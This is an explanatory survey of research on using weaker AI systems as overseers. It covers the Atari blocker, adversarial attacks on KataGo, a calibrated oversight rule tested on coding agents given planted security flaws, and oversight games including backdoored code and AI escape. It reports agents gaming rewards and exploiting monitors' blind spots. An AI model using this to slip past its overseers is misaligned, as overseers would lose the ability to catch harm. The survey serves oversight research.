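Claude Code's testers became less careful as a session went on. A weaker AI system doesn't tire in this way, so it might make a better overseer than a busy person. Researchers have tested weaker AI overseers in games, on exam questions and in programming, with mixed results.

### Early tests in Atari games and Go

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues gave a person a veto over software that was learning to play Atari games. For about four and a half hours, the person watched every frame and blocked any move that would cause a "catastrophe", such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. The researchers chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the person had to recognise danger but needed no skill at the game. A small neural network, the blocker, then learned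 to imitate the person's vetoes and took over. It let no catastrophes through in Pong and Space Invaders, and in Road Runner it cut deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. But the Road Runner agent could collect more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. After 16 million frames with an earlier version of the blocker, the agent found a corner of the screen where the blocker missed the danger, and it began dying almost as often as an agent with no overseer.

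According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most later systems for training robots still rely on a person to watch the robot, decide when to step in, and correct it. The paper's system gives these jobs to a second AI system that learns alongside the robot, and keeps the person as a backstop. An overseer that keeps learning might learn to catch a new trick like the one in Road Runner, but only after the agent had used it.

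In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Amateurs can beat their program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, by luring KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without a computer's help. KataGo was superhuman on average but not efficient relative to these players, who could see better moves for it than the ones it chose.

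KataGo's developer tried to remove the flaw by training the program on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this may have narrowed the range of attacks but didn't stop them. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the version from December 2023. The developer then added positions from the new attacks, but another attacker beat the version from May 2024.

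People can easily play these positions correctly, so a person with a veto over KataGo's moves might have prevented many of the losses. But an AI overseer is also a trained network and may have its own flaws that an agent could learn to exploit.

### A penalty for departing from the default

The Atari blocker's strictness was fixed once the blocker had taken over. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) propose Calibrated Collective Oversight, which becomes stricter after harm and more lenient when nothing goes wrong.

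The agent proposes several actions, including a default action d, and gives each a score U for how useful it should be. A group of weaker overseers also scores every action. Let q_i(a) be overseer i's score for action a. The penalty for an action is the total distance between its scores and those of the default:

Δ(a) = |q_1(a) − q_1(d)| + … + |q_N(a) − q_N(d)|

The system then takes the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), where λ is the strictness of the oversight. The table shows an invented example.

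| Action | U | Δ | Value at λ = 0 | Value at λ = 1 | Value at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious repair | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −3.0 |
| Modest repair | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Default | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At λ = 0 the overseers have no influence, and the system chooses the ambitious repair. It chooses the modest repair at λ = 1 and the default at λ = 5. The overseers don't have to propose anything or agree on what the agent should do. However, the penalty counts differences in both directions, so an action they consider safer than the default is also penalized.

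After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates its strictness:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the average loss that people are willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285, and a harmless action lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to undo the tightening from one harmful action.

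This rule leads to a bound on the average loss. Let λ_0 be the starting strictness and λ_n the strictness after n actions. Adding up all the updates and rearranging gives

average loss = α + (λ_n − λ_0) / (ηn).

If λ rises high enough, the system always takes the default, which causes no loss, so λ stops rising. Let λ_max be the level at which this happens. A single update can overshoot it by at most η, so

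average loss ≤ α + ((λ_max − λ_0)/η + 1) / n.

The last term shrinks as n grows. For example, if λ_max is 6 and λ starts at zero, the term is 7 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.07 points after 30,000.

The bound holds even if an opponent chooses the situations that the agent meets. It does rely on other assumptions:

- The default is always available and never causes a loss.
- At least one overseer gives each other action a different score from the default. Otherwise the action has no penalty, and no level of strictness can rule it out.
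- The numbers of possible situations and actions are finite.
- The system observes the true loss after every action. Overman and Bayati show that limited delays and random errors matter less and less over time, but consistent errors can keep the loss above the target.

The last assumption is hard to meet because the rule responds only to harm that somebody notices. If only one harmful action in three were noticed, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud, a recorded rate of 5% would mean a true rate of about 15%.

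Meeting the bound is also weak evidence that the overseers are good. Even with overseers that gave random scores, the system could meet the target, because it would take the default most of the time. Better overseers would let it do more useful work at the same rate of harm.

Overman and Bayati warn that the method controls long-run rates and is less suited to very rare catastrophes, which need separate checks on individual actions. The update rule relaxes a little after each harmless action and tightens only after something has gone wrong. In their coding test, it could keep relaxing until a harmful action got through or λ reached zero. This is acceptable for mistakes that people can repair, but if the first loss is irreversible, the rule tightens too late to prevent it.

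Starting cautiously with a very low target would delay that loss, but λ would then fall very slowly. With a target of one in a million and η at 0.3, it would take more than three million harmless actions for λ to fall by 1, and the system could spend most of that time taking the default.

### Did the overseers improve the coding agent?

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each one, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, or proposed changes to the code, at different levels of effort. There was a 50% chance that the researchers would tell it to put a security flaw in the highest-effort patch, but they never asked for flaws in the other two. The lowest-effort patch served as the default. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch, and each copy saw only four randomly chosen files from the project.

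| Policy | Harmful patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the patch with the most effort | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Oversight with a 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Oversight with a 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Oversight with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Oversight with a 1% target | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Always choose the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |

The researchers calculated the result for each target by replaying the choices with saved scores from a single run. The rate of harmful patches stayed close to the targets, but the agent lost most of its advantage over the default. With a 5% target, harmful patches fell from 165 to 15 and solved problems fell from 87 to 43. Always choosing the default would have solved 36. The system therefore accepted 15 harmful patches for seven more solutions than the default, which is worthwhile only if a security flaw does less than about half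 as much harm as a solution does good.

A lottery that chose the patch with the most effort for one problem in 11 and the default for the rest would have done nearly as well. It would also choose harmful patches 5% of the time, and it would solve 13.5% of the problems on average, compared with 14.3% using the overseers' scores. The difference is about two problems out of 300, which could easily be chance. With the 25% target, the advantage over a similar lottery was about four problems. The update rule's guarantee held, but the test gives little evidence that these overseers could tell harmful patches from harmless ones.

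In a simpler version of the test, the system seemed to raise many false alarms. The researchers asked for a harmful patch in only 30% of the problems. With a 5% target, the system blocked 79% of those patches, but it took the default on 66% of all problems.

The method did better in text adventure games, where the agent could gain points by lying, stealing or hurting other characters. In one game, a 15% target cut the rate of avoidable violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the agent's score. But another copy of the agent's own model chose the default move there, picking the one it judged to involve the fewest violations. An overseer of a stronger agent would not normally have such a capable judge.

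The update rule also worked well when the agent's behaviour changed suddenly. In another coding test, the share of problems with a harmful patch jumped from 20% to 80%. With a 5% target, the system chose harmful patches about 6% of the time during this period. A majority vote among the overseers, with a threshold that also adjusted over time, let through 18%.

### What happens as the capability gap grows?

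Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how an overseer's chance of success depends on the gap in ability between it and the agent. They measured general ability with Elo, the chess rating system, using people's votes on which chatbot's answer was better. In this system, a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. The researchers then had language models play four oversight games against one another and rated each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent.

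| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AI systems argue for opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out with other players which of them is secretly eliminating the rest | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

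A judge who guessed would be right half the time in Debate, so the figure for that game is less encouraging than it looks. In all four games, the estimated chance of success generally fell further as the gap widened.

The estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which people use a trusted system to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee the next. This makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. If two steps each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 64%. Engels and colleagues used whichever number of steps gave the best result for each game.

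These figures depend on straight lines that the researchers fitted to the match results and extended, assuming that neither side's skill would level off. The match results were less discouraging than the projections. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Backdoor Code, they were more successful attackers only because more of their malicious programs worked. Their working programs were no more likely to get past the overseer. The models came from 2025 or earlier and were playing roles on instruction, so the results may not apply to a much stronger agent with aims of its own.

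### Combining weak checkers

Several weak checkers may do better together than any one alone. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) had the language model Llama 3.3 70B make 100 attempts at each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. At least one attempt was right for 91.9% of the questions, but the most common answer was right for only 72.2%. The researchers call this difference of 19.7 percentage points the generation-verification gap. It measures how often the model produces a right answer that the selection method fails to pick.

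Their system, Weaver, used 33 checkers to reduce the gap to 4.2 points. It gives more weight to the more accurate checkers, and it estimates their accuracy mainly from how often they agree with one another. It needs the right answers to only about 1% of the questions.

For example, suppose half of all answers are right. One checker passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and another passes 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the first rejects an answer and the second passes it, the odds that the answer is right are

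(0.1 / 0.7) × (0.6 / 0.5) ≈ 0.17 to 1,

or a chance of about 15%. An unweighted vote would be tied. The calculation assumes that the checkers make independent errors, whereas Iyengar found that the same wrong answers tend to fool many AI judges. Weaver's gains also diminished as the researchers added checkers, because their errors overlapped.

Some of Weaver's checkers were as large as the model they were checking, so the main result is not about weaker overseers. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a checker less than 1% of the model's size to imitate Weaver's verdicts, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. This suggests that a small overseer can learn to recognise good work by a larger model, at least on familiar kinds of question and with larger models to learn from. The checker's task was easier than a veto in one respect, because it had to find the best of 100 answers,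 whereas an overseer with a veto has to decide whether a particular action is safe enough.

### Does a checker have to be stronger?

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested checkers that were at least as large as the models they checked. Each checker read the other model's answer and scored how surprising it was. A one-word answer scored 50 (1/0.02) if the checker gave it a 2% probability, and 1.25 if the checker gave it an 80% probability.

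On multiple-choice exam questions, a randomly chosen wrong answer got a higher score from the checker than a randomly chosen right one about 73% of the time (chance is 50%). A similar comparison using the answering model's own uncertainty gave 59%. A larger accuracy gap between the checker and the answering model made no detectable difference. Some of the best results came from pairing models of equal size from different families, which tended to make different mistakes.

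Stronger checkers did better on trivia questions. The figure was 78% for pairs with a large gap in accuracy and 59% for pairs with a small gap. Gorbett and Jana suggest that a checker can catch these errors only if it knows facts that the other model lacks, and models of similar ability often lack the same facts. On school mathematics problems, they found no clear relationship between the gap and the checker's performance.

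Models of equal size were not always equally capable. In one of the most successful pairs, the answering model got 56% of the exam questions right and its checker got 72%. None of the checkers was less accurate than the model it checked, so the study doesn't show whether a weaker checker would work. In one pair with almost equal accuracy on trivia, the surprise score did worse than chance.

### When people know that the model is usually right

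Checking a more knowledgeable model is also difficult because people have good reason to trust it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants could question the language model GPT-3.5 before making a final choice. They knew the model was usually right. The researchers had picked the questions so that its initial answers were right on exactly three of each person's four.

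People answered correctly 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's initial answers, so using their own judgement made the result slightly worse.

However, average accuracy is a poor measure of a veto's value. People chose the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong. The overall score implies that they also rejected roughly 100 of its 576 right answers. This trade-off would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This calculation favors the human overseers, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model itself gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people drew out contradictions or useful information by questioning the model.

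People moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, although less than when it was right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which helped when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. They concluded that the people probably helped partly because they knew things the model didn't. This is the same kind of advantage as knowing about the broken leg in Meehl's example, and it shrinks as models learn more.

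### How closely did the tests resemble a veto?

A veto matters most when harmful actions are rare, the agent is looking for weaknesses in the overseer, and a single miss could be disastrous. None of these tests combined all three conditions.

| Test | How common was harm or error? | Did the opponent or agent adapt? | What did the score measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, Atari | In Pong, about 1 in 166 observations during human oversight | Yes, by trial and error | Every catastrophe, with a goal of zero |
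| Wang and colleagues, Go | An attack in every game | Yes, it trained against KataGo | Success of an attacker seeking the worst case |
| Overman and Bayati, coding | A harmful patch in about half of the problems | No | Average rate of harm |
| Engels and colleagues | An opponent in every game | At most within a game | Average success |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | About a third of first answers | No | Average accuracy |
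| Gorbett and Jana | Often half of the answers or more | No | Average ability to rank answers |
| Recchia and colleagues | A quarter of initial answers | No | Average accuracy |

An overseer tested on a model that often makes errors looks more useful than it would be if harm were rare. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study caught about 38% of the model's errors and rejected about 18% of its correct answers. At the same rates, but with only one harmful answer in 10,000, their rejections would be worthwhile only if accepting a harmful answer did at least about 4,800 times as much harm as rejecting a harmless one.

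An overseer can sometimes withstand an agent that adapts. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues tested their blocker on an agent they had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes, and the blocker still stopped every attempt. A catastrophe in Pong meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, which looks much the same each time. The deaths in Road Runner were more varied, and the agent found one that the blocker didn't recognise. A veto is therefore likely to be more reliable against harms that always look alike.

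Rare harm also makes it expensive to train an overseer. Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

An overseer gets fewer examples of harm to learn from as the agent's behavior improves. In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one attempt every 166 observations. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching.

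Researchers can save time by planting harmful actions, as Overman and Bayati did, but this tests only whether an overseer catches harms the researchers thought of. KataGo's training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single processor, mostly for games against itself, without removing the flaw. Wang and colleagues exposed it with less than 14% as much computing power because they trained a program specifically to beat KataGo and gave it access to KataGo's network as it learned.
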